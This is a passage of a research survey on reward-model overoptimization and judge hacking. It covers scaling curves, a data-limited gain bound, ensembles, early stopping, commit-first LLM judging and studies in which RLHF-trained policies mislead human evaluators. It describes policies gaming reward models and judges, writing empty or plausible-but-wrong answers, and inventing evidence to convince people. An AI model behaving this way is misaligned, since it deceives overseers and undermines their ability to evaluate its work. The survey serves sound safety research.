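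The curves are averages over many questions, and results on single questions are much more erratic. For a question about what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer that a small proxy scored highest among ten samples was "A sponge". Among 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a negative gold score. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, so the experiment measures how far a proxy's scores depart from those of a better judge and misses any errors that both share.

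Larger proxies had higher peaks and slower declines. For best-of-n, α and β changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so each tenfold increase in parameters gave a similar improvement. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same and only β fell. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, whereas using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

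The larger, more capable policy did not exploit the judge more than the smaller one in this experiment, which compared only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from better answers and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Independent Gaussian errors cannot explain the fall, because with such errors more selection would always bring some true improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to heavily optimized answers being unlike those the proxies were trained on. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

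### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, from a model similar to that of Marklund and colleagues. Marklund and colleagues had asked how much information a designer must supply to prevent a catastrophe, whereas Aouad and colleagues asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support.

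In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent Gaussians with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given question with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs of answers without knowing their rewards, and a label for each pair records which answer is preferred. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards. A new policy may use the labels in any way it likes but can move at most K nats from the starting policy. Its average gain Δ then satisfies

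Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof establishes one limit from the search budget K and another from the data M. The smaller of the two applies.

The search limit starts from the fact that the starting policy chooses answers without regard to reward. The reward R of its answer is therefore Gaussian, and the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for any positive t. By a standard inequality, a policy K nats away can raise the average of any quantity f to at most K plus the logarithm of the starting policy's average of e^f. Taking f = t(R − μ) gives

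tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The data limit holds however far the policy moves.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which at most 2pM on average suit a new question.
2. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
3. The policy therefore gains at most Z, the amount by which the best suitable compared answer exceeds μ, or zero if none does.
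4. The quantity e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the suitable compared answers. Its average is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2).
5. Taking logarithms gives t × (average Z) ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. The best choice of t turns this into a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

With 300,000 comparisons, each relevant to every question (p = 1), the gain cannot exceed about 5.2σ. A thousand times as many would raise this limit only to about 6.4σ. If each answer suits only one question in a thousand, the limit for 300,000 comparisons falls to 3.6σ.

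Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can achieve gains that grow at the same rate. Their construction compares every pair in a small set of answers, which reveals the full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, it can rank 774 answers. The best of these is on average about 3.2σ better than a typical answer, so if p = 1, the largest gain possible with 300,000 comparisons is between 3.2σ and 5.2σ. Noisy labels reduce the gain without changing its rate of growth.

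The useful search budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the example with p = 1, the data limit takes over at 13.3 nats, and ten times as many comparisons raise it by only 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, 2.3 nats is a tenfold increase in samples, so comparisons have to grow in proportion to samples. This favors the deceiver, because drawing ten times as many samples by computer costs much less than collecting ten times as many reliable comparisons from people.

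The same budget in nats may be too strict for reinforcement learning, because a training run can use many nats without doing as much effective search as best-of-n. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average score any method could reach at each KL divergence and compared common methods with it. Best-of-n came close to this maximum, while three popular training algorithms fell well short.

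The theorem explains why quality stops improving but not why it falls. In the model, an ideal judge would score each answer by its expected reward given the comparisons. Optimizing that score, however strongly, never lowers the expected true reward, so quality levels off. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must come from scores that are worse than the best estimate the data allow.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers grouped the answers to each prompt into 300 pairs. They trained ten versions of each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each version to choose the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n as high as 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score across the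 values of n they tried.

For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √(log M) line explained at least 97% for every proxy with noiseless labels. When noise changed about a third of the labels, it still explained around 95–96% for the two proxies tested in detail, which had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Reweighting the answers to imitate ideal reinforcement learning gave similar results.

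This is good evidence that more data brings sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A line in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than the theory when the labels were noisy. The researchers fitted the height and slope of each line, so the experiment did not test the 5.2σ limit. Larger datasets also covered more prompts, so the experiment did not separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity. The gold scores were not exactly Gaussian, and the researchers did not train any policies.

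### High scores for wrong reasoning

Training did produce extreme overoptimization in an experiment with *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Developers hope that judging individual steps makes errors easier to catch. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. The policy's only reward came from a process reward model, while the researchers separately checked its final answers.

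With one judge, Skywork, the policy's average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a judge from the Qwen family, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write only a sentence promising to solve the problem. This judge detects mistakes, and the researchers scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so an answer without any mathematics was the safest.

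The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of its higher score came from style, the researchers had its solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the original policy, so style accounted for 43% of the increase. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it is not evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems had hardly improved.

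An ordinary robustness test might have missed the problem. Before any training, rephrasing ordinary solutions had changed the scores of a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average, so style seemed to have almost no effect. Optimization then found styles that raised the judge's scores.

As in the Go experiments, the policy could almost never succeed honestly, because a small policy can rarely solve AIME problems. A policy that often solved them might have improved.

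Reward models make their most extreme errors on text well outside normal writing. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model ranked first on a public benchmark scored meaningless text above good answers.

### KL limits and larger judges

A KL penalty keeps the policy near text that the judge has learned to score. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same whatever the size of the penalty, so the penalty prevented some of the decline but did not raise the peak. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

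The penalty also limits useful changes. When Coste and colleagues used it alone with a single reward model trained on noisy labels, they needed λ = 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which considerably lowered the policy's final quality. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely.

Weakening the penalty exponentially increases the effect of the judge's errors. If the judge overrates an answer by one point, the ideal policy's odds of giving that answer rather than a correctly scored one are e^(1/λ) times what they would be with a perfect judge. This factor is about 2.7 when λ = 1 and about 22,000 when λ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived the exact loss in true reward, which contains the same exponential term. A judge that is accurate enough for training with a strong penalty can therefore be far too inaccurate when the penalty is weak.

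A larger reward model delays the decline and raises the peak, but each added parameter helps less. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons resist optimization equally well, whether that accuracy comes from size or data. But larger reward models can still disagree about optimized answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models of three sizes, and at every size, models with different early training disagreed about the answers that one of them ranked highest.

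### Ensembles of judges

If reward models make different mistakes, developers can combine several and distrust any answer on which they disagree. If five models each accept 1% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only one wrong answer in 10 billion would fool all five. If they all make the same errors, 1% of wrong answers would still fool all five.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

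- the average of the five scores
- the lowest score, so that a single skeptical judge is enough to hold an answer back
- the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" (Coste et al., 2023) tested ensembles of reward models against a gold model with 7 billion parameters, using both clean labels and labels with 25% reversed. Two cautious ways of combining the ensemble's scores, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement, showed no overoptimization with best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, the largest number tested. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final quality was about 30% higher than a single model's with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones.

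Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious ensembles reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01). This penalty was a twentieth of what a single model had needed, and it did not noticeably reduce quality. Four or five judges seemed to be enough, since adding a fifth usually made little difference. The ensembles also helped when each judge was almost as large as the policy.

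Eisenstein and colleagues obtained less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained a language model five times, varying only the random seed, and then made five reward models from each version. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time. A policy can therefore learn to give different answers depending on which of two equally accurate reward models it is trained against.

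Ensembles were more useful when their members were pretrained separately. On a summarization task with the largest of these reward models, best-of-n summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% with five reward models that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with five pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was least frequent with separately pretrained ensembles. These ensembles are expensive because each member needs its own pretraining run.

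Even these ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake:

- The share of helpful-assistant answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%, although people had shown no preference for lists.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the source. People had slightly preferred both features, and training greatly exaggerated them.
- When the judges rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

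Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models are useful for flagging borderline cases but flag too few of the answers that are unlike any in their training data. On those answers, all the models may extrapolate the same pattern in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then makes a wrong score look reliable.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a matching result. As an ensemble of n judges grows, the effect of their independent errors on the policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the policy's quality approaches that of a policy trained on the average score of infinitely many such judges. Adding judges does not correct any bias in that average. This limit may also partly explain the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold model and stopped after a fixed number of steps, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human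 labels and trained each policy roughly to convergence.

An ensemble makes the deceiver's task harder by removing exploits that work on only one judge. The remaining exploits rely on errors the judges share, and adding more judges trained in the same way will not reveal those errors.

### Knowing when to stop

Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but the judge's score doesn't show where the peak is because it keeps rising. Other common training statistics don't show it reliably either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and found that they overoptimized too. With weak KL limits, the policies were often at their best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. Within each model size, neither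 the training loss nor the accuracy at predicting preferences indicated how good the policy's answers were.

Researchers have looked for signs of overoptimization inside the networks. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favor apologies. The policy's internal activations differed clearly between answers that exploited such errors and normal ones. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training, and the resulting policy beat one trained with a KL penalty. But GPT-4 judged the policies, so the comparison would miss any flaw that GPT-4 overlooks. To confirm that a detector finds exploits, researchers also need an independent way to recognize them.

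A second reward model is a convenient check on the first but may share its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a language model not trained on that data. Evaluation with the language model revealed more reward hacking, so a developer who relied on the larger reward model would have stopped optimizing too late.

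The most direct solution is to measure true quality during training. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes ending a run after several consecutive declines on a separate evaluation and keeping the best earlier version. In simulated runs based on curves like those of Gao and colleagues, this method mistakenly stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. It requires an evaluation that tracks true quality, however. Tests can provide one for tasks such as programming, but when people cannot judge a task reliably, the developer has to rely on another fallible judge.

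A developer who does not know where the peak is can still stop well before the likely range. The curves of Gao and colleagues imply how much of the maximum gain remains at different distances, whatever the values of α and β:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| Nine times | −300% | −30% |

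Stopping at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence loses little, but going far past the ideal can leave the policy worse than it was at the start. In the earlier best-of-n example, 12 samples achieve three quarters of the maximum gain, which takes 1,400 samples to reach. A cautious developer can therefore avoid most of the harm by giving up a modest amount of quality, if the improvement available before the peak is enough for the task.

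The curves may also help predict where the peak will be. A developer could have people carefully check lightly optimized answers, which are easier to judge than heavily optimized ones, then fit α and β to the results and extrapolate. Gao and colleagues successfully extrapolated from 6 nats to 10 for best-of-n. The forecast would be least reliable for a policy that later starts to manipulate its judge deliberately, because its earlier answers would give no sign of the change.

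## Language models and people judging answers without a reference solution

Developers can ask a general-purpose language model whether an answer is right instead of training a reward model on human choices. Such a judge is *reference-free* if it gets the question and the proposed answer but no correct solution for comparison. It needs no human labels, and it works on questions whose answers nobody has written down. However, it can judge an answer without solving the problem. If it only checks whether the answer looks right, the policy gets as much reward for a convincing mistake as for a correct solution.

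### A model trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a language model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, to satisfy its own judgments, made without reference solutions. The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

1. The model answered each of 128 training questions four times.
2. The same model, told to act as a strict grader, scored the answers.
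3. Training made the model more likely to write the answers it had accepted and less likely to write the ones it had rejected.
4. Zhou then compared the model's answers to 1,319 new problems with the correct ones, which played no part in training.

Zhou made the model answer in a short format without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors to exploit. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The wrong answers that passed were tidy and rather short, with arithmetic mistakes. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not widen, so rewarding the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

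Let a be the policy's accuracy, with T and F again the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. The pass rate is then aT + (1 − a)F, and it exceeds the accuracy by

(1 − a)F − a(1 − T).

Accepting wrong answers widens this judge-truth gap, and rejecting right ones narrows it. Before training, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and 96% of right ones, so the gap was already 51 percentage points. Training raised it to 74 points. More than two thirds of the final gap therefore came from the judge's initial leniency.

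The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, where a is the initial accuracy, because no pass rate exceeds 100%. This ceiling, which Zhou presents as a falsifiable prediction, is true by arithmetic as long as accuracy doesn't fall. The informative result is how close the gap came to the ceiling during training. With an initial accuracy of 21%, the ceiling was 79 points and the gap reached 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was 9 points, against a ceiling of 16. The model gave fewer wrong answers in that experiment, but the judge still accepted 54% of them after training.

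Selection without training had a similar effect. On programming problems, Zhou let a small model pick the best of 16 of its own programs. The gap grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Training a different model, Gemma, on its own verdicts raised the judge's false-positive rate from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three of five runs. The rate did not rise in the other two, so a policy may fail to find an exploit even when a lenient judge has many.

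### Panels of judges

The policy had trained only against its own verdicts, but other models also accepted its new errors as correct. The table gives the share of its wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of Zhou's three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
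| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of the 4-billion Qwen3, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did, yet it passed 55% of the wrong answers. The average over the three runs was 65%. If the members' errors had been independent, the panel would have passed 47%, so most of the failure comes from how lenient each member was, and only a small part from correlation between their verdicts. Training against one of the judges made all of them accept more errors.

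Zhou also used the panel's verdict as the training reward. The policy learned to produce answers that all three members accepted, and the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. The larger Qwen3 judge, which was not used in the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

Language models make many of the same mistakes even when nobody has optimized against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

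k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% that Kohli's simulation predicted for independent voters. Its best member did just as well alone. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

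*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated between two judges that differed only in their training seed (0.36 to 0.39) than between different models on average (0.24). Choosing varied judges therefore helps a little, as it does with reward-model ensembles, but the judges still share errors.

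Zhou proved that no ordinary voting rule can remove errors of this kind. The proof assumes that each wrong answer has a plausibility s, that every judge is at least as likely to accept a more plausible answer as a less plausible one, and that the judges decide independently for a given s. A voting rule is *monotone* if an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Majority voting and unanimity are monotone.

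1. Give each judge a random number between 0 and 1, and let it accept the answer if the number is at most its probability of accepting at plausibility s.
2. Keep the random numbers fixed and raise s. Some judges may switch from rejecting to accepting, but none can switch the other way.
3. A monotone rule never responds to extra acceptances by rejecting, so the panel's chance of accepting cannot fall.

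For example, if three judges each accept 60% of wrong answers at some level of plausibility, a panel that requires unanimity accepts 22% of them. If a policy learns to write answers that each judge accepts 95% of the time, the panel accepts 86%. The theorem does not cover a rule that rejects the most plausible answers, but such a rule would also reject most of the correct ones. Nor does the theorem apply to a panel in which some judge relies on more than plausibility, such as its own solution to the problem.

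### Committing to an answer first

The model that accepted 91% of its own wrong answers could solve 93% of the problems when it worked on them as a judge without seeing the policy's answer. Zhou therefore varied when the judge had to do its own work. In each of these conditions, the policy's answer was in view and the judge had 128 problems to check:

- When it simply scored the answer, it accepted 89% of the wrong ones.
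- When its instructions were to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, it accepted 71.9%.
- When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and accepted only a match, it accepted 1.2%.

In the last condition, *commit-first* judging, the judge solves each problem without seeing the policy's answer. On the full set of 1,319 problems, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. The results were nearly the same on the smaller sample, which contained only about 90 wrong answers. A Llama judge improved almost as much, with a false-positive rate of 3.5% when it committed first. Some of the benefit may come from extra reasoning, because in the experiments with Gemma the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the commit-first judge could write 2,048.

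Commit-first judging works because two solvers seldom make the same mistake. Let A be the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. The judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has independently produced the same wrong answer, which requires it to be wrong itself, so

F ≤ 1 − A.

With A at about 93%, the false-positive rate can be at most 7%, and it was lower because the judge's rare errors usually differed from the policy's. The bound also helps identify judges that don't work independently. The judge told to solve the problem first had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, about ten times the limit, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its supposed solution.

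Further optimization can weaken this protection. A policy that learned to agree with the judge everywhere would make only the judge's own errors. On the problems the judge gets wrong, A is zero, and the judge would accept every wrong answer. But however long the policy searches, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted would be no higher than the judge's error rate. That limit is 7% for a judge that solves 93% of problems, but 80% for one that solves 20%, which is hardly any protection.

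Zhou trained a policy using rewards from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy hardly changed, so the method prevented the exploit without teaching the policy to solve more problems.

On the harder programming problems, committing first helped only judges that were good enough at the task. With best-of-16 selection, it reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose slightly, from 59 to 64 points. A judge with 14 billion parameters still had a gap of about 23 points. Correct programs can also look quite different from one another, so comparing two programs takes more judgment than comparing two numbers.

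Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small programs in batches of eight, and a search kept the two highest-scoring programs as the starting point for the next batch. Half the score came from tests that the search could use, and half came from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Gozel counted how many of the 96 programs in each run scored highly but failed hidden tests.

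| Task | Ordinary judging, two runs | Commit-first judging, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping number ranges | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the favored program also merged ranges that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge described what the responsible line did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. Committing first removed the problem because the judge's own program was correct. In the duration task, the judge's own program accepted badly written durations that it should have rejected. One commit-first run ended with programs that received nearly perfect scores but passed only two thirds of the hidden tests, as many as the judge's program passed.

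The success on the first task may have been partly luck. When Gozel separately asked the judge to solve that task three times, it succeeded once. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded all three times, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it as an ordinary judge. Neither model solved the duration task. A few such trials cost pennies and would show a developer when committing first is unsafe, if someone has reliable tests for the trial problems. Gozel used only four small tasks, two of which left no errors to exploit. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

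The method is also not yet common. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations, from eight widely used software packages, in which a judge could commit to an answer first, and none had it do so. Nine told the judge to reason step by step with the answer it was judging already in view, which is close to the instruction that left the false-positive rate in Zhou's study at 71.9%.

### What determines how deeply a judge is fooled

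The judge's skill matters both in commit-first judging and when the judge only gives a verdict. Wang compared 12 pairings of a policy with a frozen, reference-free judge on GSM8K, using two policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 8 billion. Each judge answered only yes or no, and the reward was its calibrated confidence in "yes".

The table shows the seven pairings with the smaller policy, which started with an accuracy of 33%. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Wang set each threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers.

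| Judge (billions of parameters) | AUC at the start | False-positive rate at the start | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama (8) | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2 (7) | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama (3) | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 (1) | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
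| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

The best judge kept rejecting about half of the wrong answers, and the policy trained against it stayed as accurate as before. The weakest judges accepted almost every answer, and the policies trained against them lost most of their mathematical ability.

Most of the answers that fooled the judges contained ordinary mathematical mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The sum is 41, but the largest Qwen2.5 judge accepted the answer. Among 220 such answers that Wang examined, 127 had the wrong plan for solving the problem, 54 had an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. These mistakes are harder to notice in a quick check than the gibberish that can fool a reward model.

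Accuracy might have stayed flat because the policies were unable to learn, whatever the judge, so Wang repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, more than under any judge. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The smaller policy's falls in accuracy can therefore be attributed to the judges, but its lack of improvement cannot.

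Researchers disagree about what determines how quickly judge hacking develops. Kenton and colleagues, in their study of debate training, argue that the gap between the judge and the policy is decisive, with hacking getting worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. The alternative is that only the judge's own quality matters. Weakening the judge while keeping the policy the same cannot distinguish these explanations, because it lowers the judge's quality and widens the gap at the same time.

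Wang chose pairings of judge and policy that could test whether the gap between the two determines how soon training fools the judge. The Qwen2.5 judge with 3 billion parameters had a larger lead over the small policy, in both size and skill, than the 7-billion judge had over the larger policy. Yet training fooled the 3-billion judge more deeply and, by Wang's more lenient definition, 2.6 times sooner. If the gap determined the timing, fooling that judge should have taken at least as long. A second comparison of this kind had a result in the same direction.

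The results weakly favor the judge's own quality over the gap as the explanation. Wang measured how deeply a judge was fooled as the share of the distance from its starting false-positive rate to 100% that training covered. Across the 12 pairings, this share correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap, but the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. With only two policies, the two explanations make similar predictions in most pairings. AUC also cannot be the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge was fooled more deeply than the Llama judge, which had nearly the same AUC.

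Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The study therefore hardly tests a judge that is clearly weaker than the policy, which is the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. It also covers only one dataset, small models, and judges that could not reason before giving a verdict. A modern judge that works through each sum would probably catch the error in 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, although Gozel's results suggest that stronger judges make subtler errors.

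### Human evaluators

People also approve answers without having a solution to compare them with, and most reward models learn from their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training of this kind makes wrong answers more convincing to people. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

For the reading task, a policy with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained on people's verdicts, either on similar arguments or on general chatbot answers. For the programming task, another policy of that size earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

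Human evaluators then judged answers written before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each argument, and ten students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. The table shows the share of wrong answers they accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

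| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so they had not become careless. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the policy became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

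After training, the policy supported its wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and its arguments contradicted themselves less. Its wrong programs were more tangled, so the students relied more on tests, and some of these programs passed every test that a student wrote. Training had not exposed the policy to those tests or to these evaluators' verdicts. What it learned from satisfying an automatic stand-in also worked on people, much as the errors in Zhou's work carried over from one model family to another.

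Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this applies to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that the code for the reading task never gave the reward model the passage. It also cut the policy's copy so short that GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the excerpts to lack the information needed to answer the question. The reward model could therefore judge only how good an answer sounded, and the answer was usually a guess.

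Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward model using a newer language model, full passages for both networks and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The hacking also disappeared when they kept the newer model and prompt but left out part of the passages again, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore explains why the original policy could not learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain the hacking. They did not repeat the experiments with human evaluators or retrain the programming policy. They agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

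Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The original study did not mention this choice. It is a reasonable way to represent hurried supervision, but a policy that cannot see the evidence is a poor model of a capable one. The reading results are best taken as evidence about tasks the policy cannot do honestly, like the competition mathematics on which a small policy learned to satisfy a process reward model. The programming result has fewer problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

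People therefore seem to share the models' tendency to accept plausible errors, at least when they are short of time. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which is too long to read carefully in three minutes. The evaluators also saw the policy's answer from the start. Requiring them to commit to their own answer first might have helped, but only if they had enough time to find it.

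Human panels may be harder to fool than panels of models. By Kohli's measure, people's votes were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison favors people because the correct answer was defined as the one most people had chosen, and because nobody had trained a policy against them.

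## Judges retrained on the outputs that fooled them

Most of the language-model judges described so far were frozen. Developers who notice that a policy is fooling its judge can instead collect the outputs that fooled it, label them correctly and retrain the judge on them. If retraining works, the experiments with frozen judges overstate the deceiver's advantage.

### The cost in labels

A critic of FAR.AI's essay made this reply soon after the essay appeared. The critic had in mind a process in which people keep labeling the policy's latest outputs while it trains:

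1. The policy finds outputs that the reward model overrates.
2. Some of these turn up among the outputs that people label.
3. The people are not fooled, so their labels correct the reward model.
4. The exploit stops earning reward, and training continues.

On this view, the reward model only has to judge the current policy's outputs correctly until the next update, so poor robustness just means developers need more labels. The critic observed that larger models tend to learn more from each label, and expected commercial incentives to keep the cost of labeling manageable.

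*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* acknowledges that human correction during training helps, but warns that a policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it, or may learn to trick the people instead.

Whether people are fast enough depends on how many outputs they check. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the exploits that a policy learned had each been rewarded between 234 and 804 times beforehand. People who checked a random 1% of outputs would have seen about two to eight examples by then, which might be enough to notice the problem. If they checked 0.1%, they would have had a 21% to 55% chance of seeing even one.

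FAR.AI's side agreed that the difficulty with this kind of training is the number of labels it needs, but thought that number could be enormous. Suppose 20 features of an answer's style can each sway the judge. If each batch of labels teaches the judge to ignore one feature wherever it appears, 20 batches are enough. If each batch corrects only one combination of features, the judge needs about a million. If corrections generalized that badly, the reward model would be pointless, since people might as well score the policy's outputs themselves.

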